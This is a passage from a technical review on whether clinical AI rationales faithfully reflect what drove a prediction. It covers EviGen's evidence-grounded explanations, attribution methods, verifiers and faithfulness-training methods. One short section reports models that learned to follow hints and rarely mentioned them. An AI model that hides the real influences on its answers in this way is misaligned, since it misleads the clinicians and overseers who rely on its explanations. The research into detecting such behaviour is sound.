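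Random variation between samples can produce the negative correlation with consistency, even without shortcuts. Consider a model that ignores every concept it cites, tested at a temperature of 0.7. On a question it always answers the same way, removing a concept never changes the answer, so the score is 0. On a question where it is split 60 to 40 between two answers, the answer differs by chance after 48% of removals. The score therefore falls as consistency rises.

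Wrong answers are also likely to be less settled than right ones, which would raise their scores. Easy questions add to this effect because they often contain redundant clues, the problem model A illustrated in the previous section. MiniMax scored 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that removing concepts can leave redundant clues, and they recommend removing several concepts together.

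*Correctness Conditioning as Selection* found the opposite relationship, with correct paths somewhat more faithful than incorrect ones. It altered the reasoning, while Bolla and colleagues altered the question, and it used different tasks. Whether correct answers come with more faithful explanations may therefore depend on the test. Zaman and Srivastava found similar disagreement between tests. In some models, more than half of the paths that failed one faithfulness test because they did not mention a hint passed a different one.

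Some of the effect in Bolla and colleagues' study is probably real. For GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and MedGemma, removing a cited concept clearly changed more answers than a paraphrase did, by 9, 19 and 13 percentage points respectively. These differences indicate the influence of the cited concepts better than the raw scores do, and they do not support the claim that stable answers are less faithful.

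They don't support the reverse claim either, since a bias that all the paths share also produces agreement.

As a control, Chua and Evans added the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" to their prompts. This changed only 1% to 4% of answers, while most of their cues changed many more. A similar control would help in a clinical study, where researchers would rerun each unaltered question as often as the altered ones and also remove findings that the model had not cited. If removing cited findings changed no more answers than removing uncited ones, a clinician could not use the citations to learn what drove the prediction.

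## Explanations tied to the predictor's own evidence

Developers can avoid some of these problems by having one model make the forecast and another explain it. The first model, the *predictor*, makes the forecast. A mathematical method then gives each piece of the record an *attribution score*, which estimates how much that piece raised or lowered the forecast. A language model writes the rationale from only the highest-scoring pieces. The rationale still has no influence on the forecast, but it is based on the evidence estimated to have affected the forecast most.

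The fullest clinical example is *EviGen*, which researchers at Duke University published in September 2026. The system forecasts death within a year of a patient's last hospital discharge, for 13,394 patients in MIMIC-IV. It also forecasts later diagnoses of autism and of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), each for nearly 10,000 young children in the researchers' own health system. The children's records stop at 18 months for autism and at three years for ADHD, yet they average more than 100,000 tokens, so no clinician has time to check a rationale against the full record.

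### Queries that learn from outcomes

EviGen learns what to look for from patients' outcomes, whereas an ordinary search program retrieves text that resembles a written question. A program cuts the notes into chunks of 200 tokens, and an encoder turns each chunk into a vector of 4,096 numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The encoder also turns the descriptions of the patient's diagnostic codes into vectors. Each query is a vector of the same length that starts out random. The mortality predictor has eight queries, and the other two predictors have twelve each.

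For each patient, a gate compares the queries with the average of all the patient's vectors and switches off those that match too poorly. Each remaining query qᵢ, scaled to length 1, retrieves the four vectors most similar to it and blends them:

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, with αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · xₗ)

Here xⱼ is the vector of a retrieved chunk, and αᵢⱼ gives more weight to chunks closer to the query. A small network processes each blend, and a final layer turns the results into a probability. Training moves the query towards chunks that help predict the outcome, so the next search finds more text of that kind. A penalty stops the queries from all learning the same pattern.

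On average, 3.48 of the eight mortality queries are active, so the predictor blends at most about 14 chunks. Its forecasts therefore have far fewer possible causes than those of a language model that reads the whole record. The rest of the record still has some influence, because the gate selects which queries run using an average of the whole record.

### Integrated gradients

EviGen scores the retrieved chunks with *integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. Let F be the predictor's output, x the patient's input and x′ a neutral baseline. The score of input i is

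IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the patient's real values. Along the way, it measures how sensitive the output is to input i and adds up the results. The scores of all the inputs sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the patient and the output for the baseline. A chunk's score is the sum of the scores of its 4,096 numbers.

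The three imaginary models from the deletion test illustrate this method's capabilities and limits. Let g be 1 if the invented 52-year-old woman's record contains the rising glucose and 0 if not, and let p be defined the same way for her diabetes in pregnancy. Both are 0 in the baseline record.

| Model | F(g, p) | Change when glucose alone is missing | Score of glucose | Score of pregnancy history |
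|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: either finding is enough | g + p − gp | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: needs both | gp | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C: uses neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Integrated gradients distinguish model A from model C, which deleting one finding at a time could not do. But they give models A and B identical scores, so a clinician who discovers that the glucose value is wrong cannot tell from the scores whether correcting it would change the forecast.

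The scores also depend on the baseline. Suppose a predictor adds 0.02 to its output for every point of BMI. A BMI of 34 then scores +0.20 against a baseline of 24 but −0.12 against a baseline of 40. A developer can argue for a healthy BMI as the baseline, but a vector that stands for 200 tokens of clinical notes has no obvious neutral value.

Other attribution methods also have faults. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes that DeepLIFT, a related method that needs less computation than integrated gradients, can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. It also cites evidence that gradients can hide the true influence of attention weights, because raising one weight lowers the others. EviGen's αᵢⱼ are weights of this kind.

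### How well EviGen predicts

The table gives the AUC for each outcome. The first row shows the best result for each outcome among four language models not trained on the task. The two Llama models were trained on the same outcomes as EviGen, and IRIS is an earlier system that uses all its learned queries for every patient.

| System | Mortality | Autism | ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained language model | 0.831 | 0.691 | 0.615 |
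| Trained Llama 8B, most recent notes | 0.881 | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Trained Llama 8B, notes found by search | 0.864 | 0.689 | 0.647 |
| IRIS | 0.868 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| EviGen | 0.871 | 0.730 | 0.704 |

The comparison with untrained models favors EviGen, because only EviGen had learned from patients' outcomes. In the fairer comparison, with trained models, one model did slightly better than EviGen on mortality, where the records are short, but EviGen did best on the children's long records. EviGen also trained in under 30 minutes on one graphics processor, while the Llama model that read recent notes took 35 to 80 hours of processor time.

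Providing explanations reduced REVEAL's accuracy on one of its datasets. *EviGen* avoids this tradeoff because its language model writes the rationales after the forecast is final, so they don't affect the results in the table.

### Twenty-two checks

The language model receives the probability and the top-scoring evidence with its scores. For each item, it writes a summary, an exact quotation with a citation, a sentence or two of reasoning and the attribution score. Then it writes a short synthesis. In a simplified example, the system gives a boy a 0.84 probability of ADHD. The rationale quotes a note that his brother, father and sister have the condition (+0.3614) and another that describes him as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning he was born at 32 weeks (+0.2847).

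To evaluate the rationales, the researchers had each system cite exactly five items from the notes, then applied four checks to each item and two to the synthesis:

- A program checks that the citation points to a real document in the record, and that the quotation matches the document closely (a score of at least 90 out of 100).
- GPT-4o, which sees the rationale but not the record, judges whether the reasoning follows from the quotation and whether it adds any facts.
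- GPT-4o also judges whether the synthesis follows from the five items and whether it introduces anything else.

The researchers call a rationale "faithful" only if it passes all 22 checks. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the mortality rationales, 64.6% passed with EviGen's evidence, 32.0% with evidence from an ordinary search and 23.1% with the full record. EviGen had the highest pass rate in 11 of 12 combinations of language model and dataset, by margins of 0.6 to 45.1 percentage points. The exception was GPT-4o-mini on ADHD, where 68.7% passed with ordinary search and 60.8% with EviGen.

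Most of the improvement came from more accurate quotation. In a controlled comparison on mortality, listing the evidence item by item raised the pass rate by 9.7 to 21.2 points, depending on the language model. Choosing the evidence with integrated gradients instead of search added another 3.4 to 11.6 points.

These checks measure grounding and consistency. This fits the researchers' definition of faithfulness, which requires that the patient's record support the claims. No check reruns the predictor. If someone shuffled five positive attribution scores among the five items, the rationale could still pass, because the quotations would still match and the reasoning would still follow from them. The only evidence for the causal claim is the attribution scores, which the 22 checks do not test.

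### Synthetic errors and natural ones

EviGen's verifier, which adapts the method of the clinical-note verifier described earlier, marks doubtful steps for the clinician. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 30 versions of each of 5,400 rationales, with errors in three to seven steps per version. The errors were invented facts, altered details, vague claims, changed attribution scores and citations to the wrong document. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to label each step as correct or as one of these errors.

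On this synthetic damage, the verifier reached an AUC of 0.978, so it nearly always scored a sound step above a corrupted one. It also ranked the original rationale above a damaged version 98.8% of the time.

Every step of the original rationales is marked as correct in the training data, although a language model wrote those rationales too. In the tests above, between 35% and 48% of EviGen's mortality rationales failed at least one of the 22 checks. The verifier therefore probably learned to approve some faulty steps.

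In a published example about a man with heart failure, the verifier passed 26 of 27 steps and flagged a claim of "declining exercise tolerance", which does not appear in the quotation below it. The flag is useful, but each of the other four summaries also names a diagnosis that is not in its quotation: heart failure, stage IV kidney disease, type 2 diabetes and atrial fibrillation. These diagnoses may well appear elsewhere in the evidence, but a clinician could not confirm them from the quotations alone.

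The researchers also tested the verifier on undamaged output. Llama 70B wrote ten rationales for each of 300 mortality patients, the verifier ranked them, and GPT-4o judged their consistency. The benefit of selection can be calculated directly from the pass rates.

| Rationale shown to the clinician | Passed the judge (%) | Difference from a random pick (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick from all ten | 52.97 | |
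| Highest score | 56.67 | +3.70 |
| Second-highest score | 60.33 | +7.36 |
| Random pick after discarding the lowest score | 54.15 | +1.18 |
| Lowest score | 42.33 | −10.64 |

Choosing the top-ranked of ten rationales raises the pass rate by 3.7 points, or about 11 more passes among 300 patients. The margin of error is around 5 points, so the gain may be due to chance. The second-ranked rationales also did better than the top-ranked ones. Under the earlier selection formula, a gain of this size corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between the verifier's score and the judge's verdict.

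The evidence that the verifier can identify the worst rationale is stronger. The lowest-ranked rationale passed 11.8 percentage points less often than the other nine (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 17.6). But discarding it helps little, because a random pick would select it only one time in ten. *EviGen* therefore describes the verifier as a preliminary screening tool.

At least the selection in EviGen cannot change the forecast, because all ten rationales explain the same probability from the same evidence. In REVEAL, choosing a path can also mean choosing an answer.

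### Seven medical students

Seven medical students compared EviGen's rationales with a language model's predictions and free-form explanations, and with EviGen's evidence and scores without a written rationale. They saw all three formats for the same 20 patients and answered 30 questions about each on a five-point scale.

| | EviGen | Free-form explanation | Evidence and scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
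| Usability | 3.85 | 4.13 | 2.60 |
| Informativeness | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.10 |
| Actionability | 3.76 | 3.19 | 2.74 |
| Trust | 3.12 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| All constructs | 3.49 | 3.34 | 2.71 |

Six of the seven students preferred EviGen. The students did not see the records and had to assume that the predictions were right and the quotations genuine, so their ratings measure plausibility and ease of use. They gave the lowest overall rating to the evidence and scores alone, the part of the output most directly linked to the forecast. The language model's account of that evidence raised the ratings.

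*NEURON* (2026) found a similar pattern with SHAP, an attribution method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. Written narratives scored 0.79 for helping readers make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP scores alone. The narratives were easier to understand without leaving out the most important inputs. They mentioned the inputs responsible for 94% of the total attribution, although mentioning an input is easier than explaining correctly why it mattered.

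### Does the medical story match the predictor's reason?

EviGen's design links the forecast to evidence and that evidence to an explanation. Experiments support the first link. When the mortality predictor read only its five top-scoring chunks, its AUC was 0.868, almost the same as when it read everything it retrieved (0.871). With five chunks from an ordinary search, its AUC fell to 0.661. This comparison partly favors the top-scoring chunks, because the predictor was trained on chunks it had selected itself. But four language models independent of the predictor also did better with its five chunks than with those from the search, by 13.8 to 21.4 points. The top-scoring text therefore carries most of the predictive information, at least on average across many patients.

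However, each score applies to a whole chunk, while the rationale quotes a sentence or two from it. A chunk of 200 tokens may contain several findings, and EviGen also adds the patient's age to the top of every chunk. For the boy born at 32 weeks, the quoted sentence gives his age and sex as well as his early birth. The researchers matched the groups on age and sex, so neither should help the predictor much, but the score of +0.2847 doesn't show which words produced it.

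The story has even less basis in the predictor's calculation. According to the rationale, early birth raises the boy's risk by altering the brain's white matter and the circuits for executive control. The language model supplied this mechanism from its own medical knowledge, and it may be medically correct. But the predictor is a small network that combines vectors, and nothing in its calculation corresponds to white matter.

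EviGen's prompt also requires the reasoning to agree with the sign of the score. This prevents a crude error that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) documents in credit scoring, where a language model was given scores showing that a borrower's income and loan purpose lowered the risk, but wrote that both raised it. However, the requirement also makes the language model find a reason for whatever the predictor did. In the heart failure case, one quotation reports no significant fluid overload, mild shortness of breath and gentle treatment. Because its score was positive, the language model presented it as a sign of "ongoing instability in cardiac function". It could have presented the same quotation as reassuring if the score had been negative.

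If the predictor relies on template language, such as a standard statement that a nurse confirmed the patient's understanding, the prompt requires the language model to describe it as a sign of the patient's engagement with care. A clinician would probably prefer to know that the forecast depended on a template.

A clinician who sees "+0.3120" beside a forecast of 88% could easily misread the score as 31 percentage points. The prompt includes a warning to the language model that a score is not a change in probability, and one of its sample scores, +1.2744, is too large to be one.

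These weaknesses are easier to investigate in EviGen than in a system like REVEAL, because EviGen's predictor retrieves the same chunks every time it runs on the same record. Reruns therefore do not add the random variation that made the deletion experiments on language models hard to interpret. A researcher could delete "ex-32 weeker" from the boy's note, keep the rest of the chunk, and record the new probability.

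*Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) uses this kind of targeted deletion to test whether suspicious evidence affects a diagnosis. Removing a family history that named myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens muscles, sharply reduced two models' preference for that diagnosis, but only one model changed its top diagnosis. The paper concludes that the family history amplified the models' confidence but was not always the only reason for the diagnosis, a conclusion that an attribution score alone would not support.

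### When the rationale ignores the evidence

A language model can also fail to use the attributions it receives. In *DiagnoLLM*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to detect Alzheimer's disease from 28 clinical and genetic features. They used integrated gradients to identify the five most influential features for each patient, and a language model turned these into a report for a physician or a layperson.

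Three raters with clinical training scored 60 reports. They found that 94.2% suggested useful next steps, but only 45% referred to the key features and only 17.5% connected the evidence coherently to the conclusion. One report for a physician cited only "age", although other features had influenced the network more.

The raters also agreed with every prediction. The network was right for 88% of test patients, so a typical sample of 60 predictions would include about seven wrong ones. Unless all 60 were correct, the raters accepted some wrong predictions and the reports that justified them.

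Another experiment in the paper suggests why the stories may not match the network. In Alzheimer's patients selected because their genetic effect size was negative, the network classified 89% correctly and the language model only 39%. The language model often erred because it treated the minus sign as evidence against the disease and ignored how uncertain the number was. A language model that interprets a feature so differently from the network cannot reliably explain why the network used it. EviGen's separate fields for each quotation and score make it harder to leave a feature out, but they do not remove this difference in interpretation.

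### Concepts from inside the predictor

Attribution scores for single measurements can be too fragmented to explain a prediction. A patient in intensive care may have thousands of readings in two days, and a score for one blood pressure value at 3 a.m. means little to a clinician. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for larger patterns in the predictor's internal calculations.

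Their tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, learns to reconstruct those calculations from a few active patterns at a time. Each of its 1,280 patterns combines a few clinical variables with the periods in which they matter. One might correspond to shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure. A second component learns which patterns drive a patient's forecast by training on the predictor's outputs with only the chosen patterns and with those patterns removed. A language model then names the patterns and writes explanations from them.

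The researchers tested the method on intensive-care predictors of death, readmission and long stays, built from two hospital databases. They replaced the evidence that each method ranked highest with nearby values from the same patient and measured how much the forecast changed. On four of the five kinds of predictor, the learned concepts scored between 0.043 and 0.097, compared with 0.031 to 0.060 for integrated gradients. On the fifth, integrated gradients scored 0.067 and the learned concepts 0.016. Evidence chosen at random scored no more than 0.007. Both methods find evidence that affects the forecast, but a clinician could see a different explanation for the same forecast depending on which method the developer chose.

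Explanations based on better evidence were not clearly more faithful. A language model compared 50 pairs of written explanations and preferred the concept-based ones for their clinical reasoning by 33 to 15, with two ties. It preferred them for "faithfulness" by only 15 to 11, with 24 ties, and four hospital clinicians were also almost evenly split. Neither the model nor the clinicians could have told from reading alone whether an explanation misdescribed the predictor. Much of the advantage came from the names of the concepts, and without those names the concept-based explanations were no longer clearly better.

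Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source, so the quality of the text does not guarantee that it reflects the predictor. Clinicians gave a sample of 30 concept names average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but these ratings are also evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### FaithMed and the other meaning of "faithful"

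A developer can also train the reasoner to use evidence better, instead of moving the forecast to a separate predictor. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical questions, with a reasoner that can search medical texts before it answers. Clinicians helped write criteria for five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. An automated procedure reduced 26 initial criteria to 15, which a medical expert then reviewed.

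During reinforcement learning, a language model judges each step against the criteria for its stage. The training signal for step k of path i is

Aᵢₖ = Aᵢᴼ + λAᵢₖᴾ

Aᵢᴼ measures whether the path's final answer was better than those of other paths for the same question. Aᵢₖᴾ measures whether the step met its criteria better than similar steps did, and its weight, λ, is set at 0.05.

Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the step rewards raised average accuracy across seven medical benchmarks from 41.0% to 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoner and from 56.5% to 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The average gain is 5.8 points, as stated in the paper's abstract; the figure of 10.8 in the introduction does not match the results. The timing of the reward matters, since the smaller reasoner's accuracy was only 41.5% when it received one overall score for its reasoning instead of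 a score for each step.

The reasoning also met more of the criteria. The larger reasoner's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4. Some improvement was to be expected because the training rewarded these same criteria.

FaithMed trains language models to produce grounded and medically sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call reasoning unfaithful when it departs from the patient's case, cites irrelevant passages or makes claims that the retrieved texts do not support. The judge is given only the reasoning step, the evidence and the criteria, so its rewards do not depend on what caused an answer. The same is true of the step labels described earlier.

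One of the printed examples concerns a 12-year-old with leprosy and four numb patches of skin. The trained reasoner cites a guideline that calls for three drugs when there are six or more patches, and recommends two drugs. A clinician would want to read this explanation, but it doesn't show whether the number of patches decided the answer. To find out, a researcher would have to change "four" to "six" and see whether the recommendation changed.

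*MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in a similar sense. It rewards a correct answer only if the cited passages sufficiently support the claims, as judged by a model that tests whether one text implies another.

### Training on the results of interventions

A few researchers have turned the tests of causal faithfulness into training signals. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of a model's reasoning with a false or different statement and measures the effect on the answer. For a question q, reasoning r and answer a, the score of step i is

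log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r⁽ⁱ⁾)

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning with that step replaced. If the replacement lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. Fine-tuning then makes the model depend more on what it writes. The experiments used arithmetic and general facts. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025) also builds causal constraints into training.

Like the test that edits a model's reasoning, this kind of training would miss an unstated influence that led the model to write the step. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* addresses such omissions. The model first learns to predict whether an inserted piece of information will change its own decision. Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations whose mentions of such information match its measured influence. The researchers measured influence only once, on the original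 model, so some of the measurements go out of date as training changes the model's decisions.

Ordinary training can make omissions worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. Models rewarded only for correct answers learned to follow the hints, including the wrong ones, and rarely mentioned them. Modified training methods improved the faithfulness of the reasoning. Models trained on hospital data could learn to follow diagnoses copied from old notes in the same way, since those diagnoses are usually right.

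Interventions have entered clinical training too, but for other purposes:

- *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model on 16,000 edited and control views of medical images, so that its answers follow the evidence in the picture.
- *MedGuideX* (2026) trains a model to work out what a clinical guideline would recommend if a patient's details were different. The right answers come from the guideline, and not from what moved the model's own decision.
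- *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) finds concepts inside a mortality predictor and suppresses those that reflect artefacts of the data. This changes what the predictor relies on, but the predictor writes no rationale.

Yeo and colleagues trained a component by keeping and dropping concepts. This comes closer, since the component learns which concepts affected a particular forecast. It selects evidence but does not evaluate the text that a language model writes about that evidence.

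Other clinical researchers use interventions only when the system is running. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has language models edit the findings in a case and measure how far their confidence in each diagnosis shifts. Acting as specialists, the models then use these shifts as arguments in a discussion. With one eight-billion-parameter model, average accuracy reached 39.0%, an improvement of 13.2% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Two physicians, both among the paper's authors, also found fewer factual errors in the reasoning. The edits inform the discussion, but a language model still writes the final explanation, so that explanation needs its own test.

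No published clinical system appears to train a rationale writer or verifier on whether the stated reasons affected the prediction. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026) calls the faithfulness of reasoning "the clearest gap" in clinical evaluation and names Afolabi and colleagues' redaction experiment as the closest attempt to fill it.

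EviGen's predictor could easily supply the missing labels. A program could delete each quoted sentence from its chunk, rerun the predictor and record the change in the predicted probability. Unlike the labels in the earlier sections, these would depend on what the predictor did. A verifier trained on them could learn to flag a medically sensible sentence that had no effect on the forecast, which EviGen's present verifier is not trained to do.
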